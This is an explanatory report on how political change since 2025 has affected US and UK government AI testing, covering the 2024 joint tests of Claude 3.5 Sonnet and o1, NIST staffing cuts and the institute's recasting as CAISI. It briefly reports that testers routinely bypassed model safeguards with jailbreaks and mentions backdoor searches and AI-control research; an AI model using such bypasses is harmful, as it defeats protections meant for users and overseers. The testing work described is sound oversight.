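# How political change since 2025 has affected government AI testing in the United States and the United Kingdom

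## How government AI testing began and what it depends on

In government AI testing, public employees measure what advanced AI models can do and how well their safeguards hold. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced a body for this work in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a survey by the think tank IAPS, counts five other jurisdictions that followed with similar offices.

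The British testing body opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. This report calls it "UK AISI" under both names. The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Both bodies have worked mostly through voluntary agreements with the companies whose models they test.

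### What happens in a pre-deployment test

In pre-deployment testing, government staff examine a model before its developer releases it. They ask practical questions, such as whether the model could help a beginner break into a computer network. The best-documented early case is the joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, for which US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a detailed method.

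The developer first gives staff access to the model for a limited period. Staff then try out their tests on a "development set" of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for problems that held the model back but had nothing to do with its ability, such as a confusing prompt or a faulty test environment. They fix what they find, run the full set of tasks, then review the results and write up their findings. With Sonnet, staff found a few bugs in the tasks only at that last stage.

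Much of the skill in testing lies in fixing whatever keeps a model from performing at its best, which testers call elicitation. If the test software garbles a model's commands, a tester may wrongly conclude that the model cannot attack a server, and the government will be falsely reassured. Testers also have only a short time to learn what a model responds to, while users will have months.

For hacking and programming tasks, staff turn the model into an agent by connecting it to software tools and letting it act in a series of steps. Their program sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything tried so far. The model replies with its reasoning and a proposed action. The program converts that action into a command, runs it inside a sealed-off virtual computer and adds the output to the record. This repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps.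 The tools include a command line, a Python interpreter and, for hacking tasks, a program for taking apart compiled software.

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets. The institutes often used a measure called Pass@N, the fraction of tasks the model completed at least once in N attempts. This suits tasks where a user could easily see that an attempt had failed and start over. When the institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, it solved 35% of a set of hacking challenges on an average single attempt and 45% at least once in ten attempts (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

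A score is hard to interpret without a baseline, so staff compare the new model with models already on sale and, in some areas, with human experts. A capability that anyone can already buy adds less risk. Staff also estimate the uncertainty in the score. The standard error is *s*/√*N*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores across *N* tasks. For a model that solves about a third of 40 tasks, this is roughly seven percentage points, so a small gap between models is weak evidence of a real difference.

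Staff report their first findings to the developer before release, and the company decides what happens next. Both institutes stated in the Sonnet report that nobody should take their results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

### How the two institutes began

The British government moved first, setting up an expert taskforce in spring 2023 with £100 million in start-up money, as IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* reported at the time. That May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each to agree to give his government early access to their models. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) calls this the first such agreement between any country and the leading laboratories.

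When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, it had almost nobody to do the testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), where the taskforce sat, had about 1,500 civil servants, but only one was a researcher in frontier AI, the field's term for the most capable models. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's team had over 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, according to its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The second report, by Hogarth in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put the figure at 150 years. It also described persuading leading researchers to join the government as the taskforce's hardest challenge, because companies offered far more money and often more prestige.

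Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported that it had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, gives the number as just over 30. The AI Security Institute now lists more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year.

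The American institute started with less money. On November 1, 2023, the Department of Commerce announced that it would establish US AISI within NIST at President Biden's direction. VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* described NIST as underfunded, with about 3,400 staff and a budget of just over $1.6 billion. VentureBeat could not establish where the institute's money would come from. Congress's spending legislation for fiscal year 2024 then provided $10 million to set up the institute, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*.

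TIME put the British institute's budget at around ten times that of its American counterpart. The comparison is slightly unfair because Britain's £100 million was start-up money, while the American $10 million came from a single year's appropriations, but the British institute had more money by any reading of the figures.

Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic policy adviser, became US AISI's first director, with Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named five more leaders, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and already sat on the British taskforce's advisory board. In June 2024 NIST (2024) said the team came from frontier laboratories, universities and government and had offices in San Francisco and Washington, but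 did not give its size.

### What the developers agreed to

Under Sunak's deal, the three companies promised "early or priority access", but nobody had settled what that meant. According to TIME, which gives the fullest account of the negotiations, British officials first asked for the models' weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained neural network, and they are a company's most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials then found that they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

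If the model stayed on the company's computers, employees could watch the government's tests, and some researchers worried that the company could then adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves. Officials concluded that the companies held the power, and that staying on good terms with them was better than a confrontation that might end the access altogether.

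On August 29, 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Each set a framework for US AISI to receive major new models before and after their public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. US AISI would also suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with UK AISI.

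A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that it is not legally binding. A company could therefore go back on its promise and withhold its next model from testing without breaking any law.

US federal laboratories can also sign a firmer kind of agreement, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which is a contract for a specified piece of research. Congress created CRADAs in the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986. According to NIST, the US center has signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation. Under a CRADA, the laboratory commits staff, facilities, equipment or intellectual property, but may not pay its partner. The partner contributes its own resources, which can include money. The agreement settles in advance who owns or may license any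 inventions. The laboratory must keep the partner's trade secrets confidential, and it can withhold the results of the joint work from disclosure for up to five years.

This confidentiality protection matters a great deal to developers because it addresses the fear that giving a model to the government will leak its secrets. Companies enter CRADAs voluntarily. Each agreement covers only the work written into it, and either side can usually leave on written notice. A developer that signs one for this year's model makes no commitment about the next model unless the agreement includes it.

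### What the teams could do by the end of 2024

The two joint tests of late 2024, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, are the clearest record of what the institutes could do before the change of administration in Washington. The Sonnet test covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The o1 test covered everything except safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two then compared findings. The main scores come from two reports by US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

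| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| US AISI: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither model was a large advance. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 hacking challenges (32.5%), one fewer than the best comparison model. o1's notable result was limited to cryptography, where it solved three challenges that none of the other models had solved.

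The safeguards did worse. US AISI tested Sonnet with publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. UK AISI routinely bypassed the safeguards with a mix of public and private jailbreaks. In biology, Sonnet alone scored well below human experts on most question sets, but with specialist software from US AISI it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI published none of its biology results.

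The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied for testing kept making mistakes when calling tools and formatting its output. Staff rewrote prompts and built in simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, then ran the full set of tasks. Problems remained, so they went back to the practice tasks and ran the full set again. Hacking specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology, and an outside contractor would have trouble bringing all these specialists together.

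UK AISI was further along than US AISI. US AISI relied mainly on public benchmarks, such as Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from Stanford. UK AISI had written 32 of its 47 hacking challenges itself and kept them private, which makes it less likely that the answers were in a model's training data. US AISI also ran Cybench on agents based on Inspect, testing software that UK AISI had built and released publicly. This gave US AISI a working tool early, and it meant that some of its testing capacity came from UK AISI.

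The published summary gives o1 a score of 36% on "apprentice"-level hacking tasks, but the technical report gives 46%, the same as the best comparison model. Both institutes called their findings preliminary and wrote that longer access and more resources would have supported firmer conclusions. They also spent far less on running the models than it would cost to have a human do the same work, so the scores may be too low.

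In a third exercise that autumn, the two institutes and their counterpart in Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three standard benchmarks. NIST said the aim was to learn how to run a joint test rather than to produce new results.

By January 2025 UK AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release, according to TIME. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies changed anything as a result, because the institute often didn't publish its results or the companies' responses.

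### What testing capacity consists of

The joint tests drew on several things at once, and different people control them.

| Component | Who can withdraw it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| People | The staff, by resigning; the agency, by dismissing them | Days for a US employee on probation; at least 30 days' notice, with a right of appeal, for most permanent US staff |
| Tools: test software, private tasks, records of past runs | Nobody can recall open-source software; the department controls the rest | Slowly, as the people who understand them leave |
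| Computing power | The department that pays for it or allots it | At the next budget or allocation |
| Security clearances | The agency that grants them | At once |
| Access agreements | The developer or the government | By the next model release |
| Mandate: the tasks and risk areas a government assigns | The president or Commerce Secretary in the US; the prime minister or responsible minister in the UK | In a day |

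A testing team needs staff with security clearances to handle the secret material that shows whether a model's answer about, for example, a nuclear weapon is correct. In October 2024 a national-security memorandum from President Biden gave US AISI the job of testing new frontier models and working with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. Testing also requires computing power, and the British have a clear lead there on paper, with priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion.

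The components also depend on one another. If an institute loses its best researchers, developers have less reason to give it access to their models, and without models to test, good researchers have less reason to stay. Most of the components depend on government funding, which Congress approves each year in the United States and which passes through DSIT's accounts under Treasury control in Britain.

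The mandate is the easiest component to change because neither body had its own statute. The British taskforce described itself as functionally part of DSIT, whose ministers answered for it to Parliament. No act of Parliament created it or its successor, so a minister could rename, redirect or close it. US AISI grew out of a presidential order and a decision by the Commerce Secretary. The $10 million appropriation allowed spending but did not fix the institute's duties or guarantee that it would exist the following year. NIST has a basis in statute, but that protects the agency, not any one office within it. Members of Congress have since introduced bills to give the US center a basis in statute.

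### Probation at NIST

New US civil servants begin on probation. Under the general rules, this lasts one year for most jobs filled by open competition and two years for most jobs in the "excepted service", which has separate hiring rules. Employees promoted to supervisor for the first time also serve a probationary period. *Executive Actions Reshaped Probationary Employment Rules and Reduced Staff Levels* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes all of these employees as having limited job protections.

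NIST has run its own personnel system since 1988. Under it, scientists and engineers can remain on probation for up to three years, because one year is often too short to judge research. According to NIST's operating manual (2007), the supervisor decides each year whether to end the probation, continue it or terminate the appointment. The rule covers the "ZP" career path, which NIST defines as scientific research, engineering and advanced technical work, so it applies to the kind of staff who test AI models.

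The three-year probation also comes with fewer rights than probationers had elsewhere in government. Two federal court decisions, in 1999 and 2002, made it difficult for NIST to use the full period, because the law protected people who had completed a year of continuous service even if they were still on probation. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2012) therefore waived the relevant passages of law for its scientific staff. It also waived their right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal for federal employment disputes. In the rest of the government, a dismissed probationer could at least appeal to the board by claiming discrimination over party politics or marital status, as the legal commentary *OPM proposed rule on probationer appeals* (2026) explains.

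Since then the general rules have moved closer to NIST's. President Trump's April 2025 order, *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service* (Federal Register, 2025), reversed the default, so a new employee's job now ends with the probationary period unless the agency certifies, in the last 30 days, that keeping the person advances the public interest. The agency must give written notice of a dismissal, but the order sets no minimum notice period. The old appeal route closed in June 2025. A narrower one opened on September 2, 2026, with appeals going to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency. OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* limits these appeals to four groups, the main one being competitive-service employees who have not completed a year of continuous service. Read literally, the rule excludes most NIST scientists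 in their second or third year of probation.

Long probation does more damage to a new office than to an old laboratory, where most of the staff finished theirs years ago. Under the 2007 procedures, even a federal scientist had to start a new probationary period after coming to NIST through direct hiring, the fast route for shortage occupations such as computer science. Earlier service counted only if it was in the same department and the same line of work, with a break of less than 30 days. Staff still on probation were the easiest to remove in the dismissals of early 2025. A researcher who joined US AISI from a university in August 2024, the month of the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, had five months of service when the administration changed and could have remained on probation until August 2027.

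## January to May 2025: a revoked order, a departing director and the probationary layoffs

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. US AISI, which had grown out of that order, stayed open, but most of its staff were still on probation and it had received no word on what the new president wanted from it.

### A new policy and two vacancies

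A new order in January 2025 called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The administration kept the institute in place, according to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a WIRED article reposted by EMEA Tribune.

NIST had no permanent head at the time. Its director, Laurie Locascio, had left on December 28, 2024 for the American National Standards Institute, a private standards body, and NIST (2025) announced that Chuck Romine would serve as acting director. On February 5, Elizabeth Kelly left US AISI, a year after becoming its first director. She announced her departure on LinkedIn and wrote that the institute's future was "bright". The report in Insurance Journal (2025) gives no reason for her decision. Kelly had helped write Biden's 2023 order (Whitford, 2025, *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*). Officials close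 to one president often leave when the next takes office, so her exit is weak evidence of what the administration planned for the institute.

About 100 countries met in Paris for an AI summit on February 10 and 11. Vice President JD Vance led the US delegation, which included Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A few days earlier, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had cancelled the trips of US AISI representatives. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported instead that nobody had invited the institute's staff. Reuters' more detailed account also reported cancelled trips for other officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, so the institute's absence doesn't show that anyone had singled it out.

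Vance told the summit that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). Britain didn't sign either, and renamed its institute days later. According to Axios, observers took Vance's speech as a sign that US AISI's focus would change even if the institute kept all its staff.

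### 497 planned, 73 dismissed

On inauguration day, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sent federal agencies a memo suggesting they consider dismissing probationary employees, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025). Over the following weeks, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), pushed for such dismissals across the government.

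On February 19, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about one in seven of its employees. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, which subsidises American semiconductor factories and research. Axios wrote that the cuts meant US AISI "is gutted", but gave no figure for the institute.

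Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, was more cautious. It put the number of layoffs at "as many as roughly 500" and reported that some employees had received verbal notice, but some of its sources said officials had not yet decided how many people would go. It said only that US AISI staff "could also face cuts". Axios itself added the qualifier "if they go through" the next day. It also said it could not tell whether the administration was targeting the institute for its work or simply dismissing the people easiest to fire.

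NIST planned to start dismissing probationary employees on February 28 but paused because of a court ruling in California, GovExec (2025) reported. It dismissed 73 people on March 3. Axios reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that none of the 73 were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) also gave the figures of 73 and 42.

NIST dismissed about 15% of the people it had reportedly planned to dismiss. The reports don't explain the difference. According to Axios, Commerce kept some CHIPS staff because the office was still paying out money to companies. Others on the list may have resigned first, or officials may have reconsidered the plan after two weeks of criticism, but there is no direct evidence for either.

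### Where the story of a gutted institute came from

According to some later accounts, US AISI lost most of its technical staff in these layoffs. This conflicts with Axios's report of the outcome. The claim probably originated in coverage from February 19 to 21, when writers began to treat a planned cut as a completed one.

The wording changed quickly between reports. Axios used "gutted" as its own summary of what the cuts would mean, but *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presented this as what Axios's sources believed would happen. The Hill wrote that the layoffs could affect up to 500 staff "in the AISI or Chips for America", although the original figure covered all of NIST and included postdocs.

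On February 21, ten days before NIST dismissed anyone, Frazier (2025) wrote in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* that Trump was "firing hundreds of AI experts" and compared the 500 with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022. But many of the 497 worked on semiconductor subsidies, and nobody had reported how many worked on AI. WIRED reported in March that NIST had fired "dozens of employees". This was true, but because the article was about US AISI, readers could easily think the dismissals were all at the institute.

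The evidence supports the smaller figure. Three outlets reported 73 dismissals, 42 of them in the CHIPS offices, so US AISI could have lost at most 31 people, and that many only if no other part of NIST lost anyone. If Axios is right that none of the 73 were technical staff, the institute lost no testers on March 3, though it may have lost policy or administrative staff.

Axios's line about technical staff is a single sentence from unnamed sources, and it doesn't define "technical". Nextgov reported that NIST had hired the 42 CHIPS employees under a law meant to bring in "scientific, engineering, and professional personnel", so some of them may well have had technical backgrounds. This leaves some doubt about the 73 as a whole, but it doesn't support the claim about US AISI, because the 42 worked on semiconductors.

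The career of Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, also fits the smaller figure. He was a recent hire, having joined in April 2024, and he returned to the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit he founded, only in August 2026. *Returning to ARC* announced the move. One person's career cannot show what happened to the rest of the team, but a purge of the technical staff would probably have included its best-known member.

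### What the courts changed

Two lawsuits challenged the dismissals of probationary workers across the government. Unions and civic groups filed the first in California, arguing that OPM had ordered other agencies to fire their workers, which it had no legal power to do. The government replied that OPM had only offered guidance and left the decision to each agency. Judge William Alsup sided with the unions on February 27, and OPM then revised its guidance to make clear that it was not requiring agencies to dismiss anyone.

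This ruling made NIST pause for a weekend. It named the Defense and Veterans Affairs departments and several smaller agencies, but not Commerce. "NIST apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it," one dismissed employee told GovExec. On March 13 Alsup ordered six departments, again not including Commerce, to offer reinstatement to their dismissed probationary employees. The White House press secretary called the order "absurd and unconstitutional", Michigan Public (2025) reported.

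The second case did cover Commerce. A group of states led by Maryland argued that the government had carried out mass layoffs without following the rules for them. The government said it was dismissing people for poor performance. On March 13 Judge James Bredar found that the dismissals were really a "reduction in force", the legal term for cutting jobs. Agencies that do this must follow set procedures, including notifying the state when they lay off 50 or more people in one area. Bredar ordered 18 agencies to take back their probationary employees, according to FedScoop's *Agencies that fired 25,000 federal workers comply with court-ordered reinstatements*. *Judges Order Immediate Re-hiring of Fired Probationary Employees* (Zhang, 2025) also lists Commerce among the agencies that had to comply.

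Commerce complied but did not let the dismissed employees return to work. On March 17 its acting general counsel wrote to them that the department was reinstating them and placing them on paid administrative leave, as Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025) reported.

That lasted about three weeks. An appeals court cleared the way for the dismissals on April 9, and Commerce then told workers at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration that their original dismissals stood. Douglas and Volcovici reported this only for that agency. The same court order had protected the 73 people from NIST, which is also part of Commerce, so the same thing probably happened to them. If so, by the end of April the litigation had won them a few weeks' pay but had not put any of them back to work.

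### Resignations, buyouts and headcounts

NIST lost far more people through resignation and retirement than through dismissal. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025) reports that its staff had shrunk by about 420 by May 2025. If the 73 probationers were the only people dismissed, they accounted for about a sixth of the loss.

The rest left through three voluntary programmes. The first was deferred resignation, which the government offered to most federal workers in a late-January email with the subject line "Fork in the Road". Employees who accepted agreed to quit and kept their pay for several months. NIST later offered early retirement to staff who would not normally have qualified yet, and cash payments to people willing to leave. These programmes were open to experienced staff with full job protection, who could not be dismissed in the probationary layoffs. They were legally voluntary, but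 employees who expected layoffs might have felt they had little choice.

The Computer Security Division, which sets standards for encryption and other protections, lost several of its most senior people this way. Its chief, Matthew Scholl, left on April 30 after more than 20 years at NIST. Cybersecurity Dive reported that two of his group leaders, Tim Hall and David Ferraiolo, left in the same round with roughly ten others. Scholl declined to comment on his reasons. Staff losses continued after May, and by early 2026 NIST had lost more than 700 positions, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026).

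| Part of NIST | Staff before | Known loss or later headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | About 3,400 in February 2025 | About 420 fewer by May 2025; more than 700 positions lost by early 2026 |
| Information Technology Laboratory | No figure for early 2025 | About 89 lost over the year; 289 left in early 2026 |
| Computer Security Division, part of that laboratory | 95 in February 2025 | More than 20% lost by spring 2025 |
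| US AISI | No figure | No figure |

The last row matters most here. Public figures include no headcount for US AISI before or after the layoffs, so they don't show how much it shrank. Applying NIST's overall rate of loss to the institute would be a mistake. Most of the institute's staff were recent hires, so few would have been close to retirement, but AI companies would have been glad to hire them.

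Kelly's resignation is the clearest senior departure from US AISI in these months. The timing and reasons are less clear for the departures of two other senior AI specialists at NIST, Reva Schwartz and Elham Tabassi, US AISI's first chief technology officer. There is no good evidence that NIST dismissed either of them.

### The argument over the cuts

The administration defended the dismissals as part of a general effort to shrink the government and cut spending. It gave no public reason specific to US AISI, and neither NIST nor Commerce answered requests for comment from Fortune or Bloomberg. The administration's statements on AI policy were about competing with other countries and removing obstacles to innovation.

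At his confirmation hearing in January, the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, promised to review the department's AI programmes, but he also praised NIST's scientists, saying they "understand AI technology". He wanted NIST to set AI standards for the rest of the world to follow, with a light touch like the one it had used in cybersecurity. Some Republicans in Congress wanted to keep the institute under a different name. Representative Jay Obernolte said in February that he would reintroduce a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

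Budget cuts don't explain the losses of early 2025. Congress kept NIST's research budget at $857 million, the same as the year before apart from projects earmarked by individual members, and NIST planned to spend $10 million of it on AI. The president's 2026 budget request, however, would have cut the whole agency from $1,157 million to $832 million. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the White House justified the proposed cut by objecting to NIST's climate-related grants, not its work on AI.

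Critics mostly argued that the cuts would defeat the administration's own aims. In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned that the cuts, "if confirmed", would deprive the country of the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. He called the savings trivial. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called cutting NIST "a gift to China".

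Jim Secreto, a Commerce official under Biden, told Axios that even an administration that wanted a new policy would need skilled nonpartisan staff to carry it out. A team that can measure whether a model helps with hacking is as useful to a government worried about China as to one worried about safety.

Frazier argued that dismissing NIST's staff would slow the president's projects along with everyone else's, because NIST does the technical work for AI policies that others choose. He therefore disagreed with a defense that supporters of the layoffs might offer, that removing cautious officials would let AI develop faster. He was less surprised by cuts at US AISI, because the Biden administration had created it to pursue an approach that Trump had rejected. Frazier also expected visible weakness in Washington to encourage the states to pass their own AI laws, which the administration did not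 want.

Much of this criticism was about a cut of nearly 500 people that didn't happen. Frazier argued that AI experts who saw how easily the government could fire new employees would hesitate to join. That warning holds up better, because it doesn't depend on how many people NIST dismissed. For two weeks US AISI's staff had reason to think they were about to lose their jobs, and anyone considering an offer from the institute could read about it in the news.

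### New terms for research partners

In early March NIST also changed its requirements for members of US AISI's consortium, sending them a new version of the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) they had signed. The consortium was made up of companies and research organisations that helped the institute with its work on standards and testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had joined about a year earlier, but Musk's xAI and Tesla had not.

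WIRED compared the new text with the old one and found that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members. NIST had added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It had also dropped work on tools to label AI-generated content and trace where content came from. One working group now had the task of developing testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

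Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* linked the new wording to the January order, which used the same language about ideological bias. It also described NIST as telling scientists to remove all references to AI safety from their objectives. That is broader than the change WIRED found, which was to the list of skills and tasks in the agreement.

Researchers who worked with the institute disagreed about how much it mattered. One, who spoke to WIRED anonymously for fear of reprisal, said the administration had removed safety and fairness "as things it values for AI" and predicted that ordinary people would suffer from discriminatory systems. Stella Biderman, the executive director of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group in the consortium, thought the changes came more or less directly from the White House and was not surprised that "rewriting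 the plan was necessary to continue to exist".

WIRED could not establish whether anyone at the White House had been involved, or whether the new wording would change much of the research. Labelling AI-generated content and studying fairness were also different from the hacking and biology tests that US AISI had run on new models in 2024. The new text applied to the consortium, while the institute got access to unreleased models through separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

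## June 2025 to March 2026: the US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The new administration took four and a half months to announce its plans for US AISI. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was turning it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would stay inside NIST and take on six tasks.

### The old tasks and the new ones

Lutnick presented the change as an end to regulation, although US AISI had no power to regulate anyone. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. Carvao (2025), a commentator at the Harvard Kennedy School, found the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick also promised to hold AI systems to national security standards.

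The new list of tasks departed less from the institute's earlier work than the speech did. The table compares the tasks in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) with US AISI's work in 2024. The 2024 tasks come from the institute's agreements, its joint tests and the General Services Administration's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), which announced extra money for the institute.

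| Area | US AISI in 2024 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to American models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Risks | Hacking, biology, software and AI development, weak safeguards | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Guidance | AI safety and risk management | Security, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
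| Fairness; labelling AI-generated content | Part of the consortium's work until March 2025 | Not mentioned |
| Foreign models | Not among the listed tasks | Capabilities, adoption, security flaws and "malign foreign influence" |
| Work abroad | Joint tests and a network of similar institutes | Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation; US "dominance" of standards |
| Work with other agencies | Help from security and health agencies; classified tests with the National Security Agency | Unclassified tests, coordinated with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |

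The main testing work continued, but the word "demonstrable" could narrow it. Testers can easily demonstrate hacking ability, because a model either breaks into the test server or fails. Showing that a future model might escape its developer's control is much harder, and an official who disliked research on that question could argue that it fell outside the mandate.

The new work on foreign models includes searching for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone can trigger later. CAISI's new role also includes opposing foreign regulation, which is a different kind of work from testing. A government whose AI law CAISI has argued against may be slower to accept its measurements as neutral.

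In July Carvao described the renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie instead called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao's view fits Lutnick's language and the international tasks, while MacKenzie's fits the work most testers would be doing.

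### What the AI Action Plan added

On July 23, 2025, the White House published a national AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), from an archive of AI policy documents, names CAISI in 16 different recommendations. The White House wanted CAISI to lead three kinds of evaluation:

- tests of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers;
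- tests of rival countries' AI systems for security flaws and foreign influence, with assessments of how capable and widely used those systems are;
- tests of Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, with publication "as appropriate".

Under most of the other recommendations, CAISI would help another agency or share the work. It would help gather intelligence on foreign AI projects, write standards for high-security data centres, and set up a centre for sharing warnings about AI security threats. It would also hold meetings at least twice a year for federal agencies and researchers to compare testing methods.

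The plan widened the June mandate by adding nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons to the list of risks and giving CAISI a part in a military research programme on interpretability and AI control. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) explains these as understanding how AI systems work and "ensuring AI systems remain in human control". At the same time, the White House told NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its general guide to AI risk. The administration was dropping work on social harms while keeping, and in some areas expanding, work on catastrophic harms.

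None of this was legally binding. IFP, a think tank that wants more funding for CAISI, points out that the plan uses "should" rather than "shall" in its recommendations to agencies. A strategy document also cannot provide money, which has to come from Congress or from funds an agency already controls.

### The center's funding

Congress gave the institute up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024. In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the government, added another $10 million. Representative Haley Stevens told FedScoop that this was a "one-time grant", but IFP calls it a loan, which would normally have to be repaid from a later budget. Stevens and Representative Jay Obernolte had also asked Congress for another $10 million but did not get it.

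| Fiscal year (begins the previous October) | From Congress | From the modernization fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | Award announced in July, for use in 2025 and 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | NIST planned $10 million for AI; the center's share is unclear | About $5 million | Unclear |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | About $5 million | About $15 million |

The new tasks came with almost no new money. The modernization fund made its award a year before the Action Plan, mainly to help federal agencies check AI systems before using them. Congress did not finish the 2026 budget until January 2026, after a record-long government shutdown. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, legislators set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, so NIST could spend less on CAISI. Congress had set the same maximum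 two years earlier, when the institute had far fewer tasks.

IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration had asked of it. IFP worked out how many people each task would take, using staffing at UK AISI and interviews with testing organisations, and assumed that each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year in pay and overheads. The tasks came to $52 million, and management, support staff, contractors and computing made up the rest.

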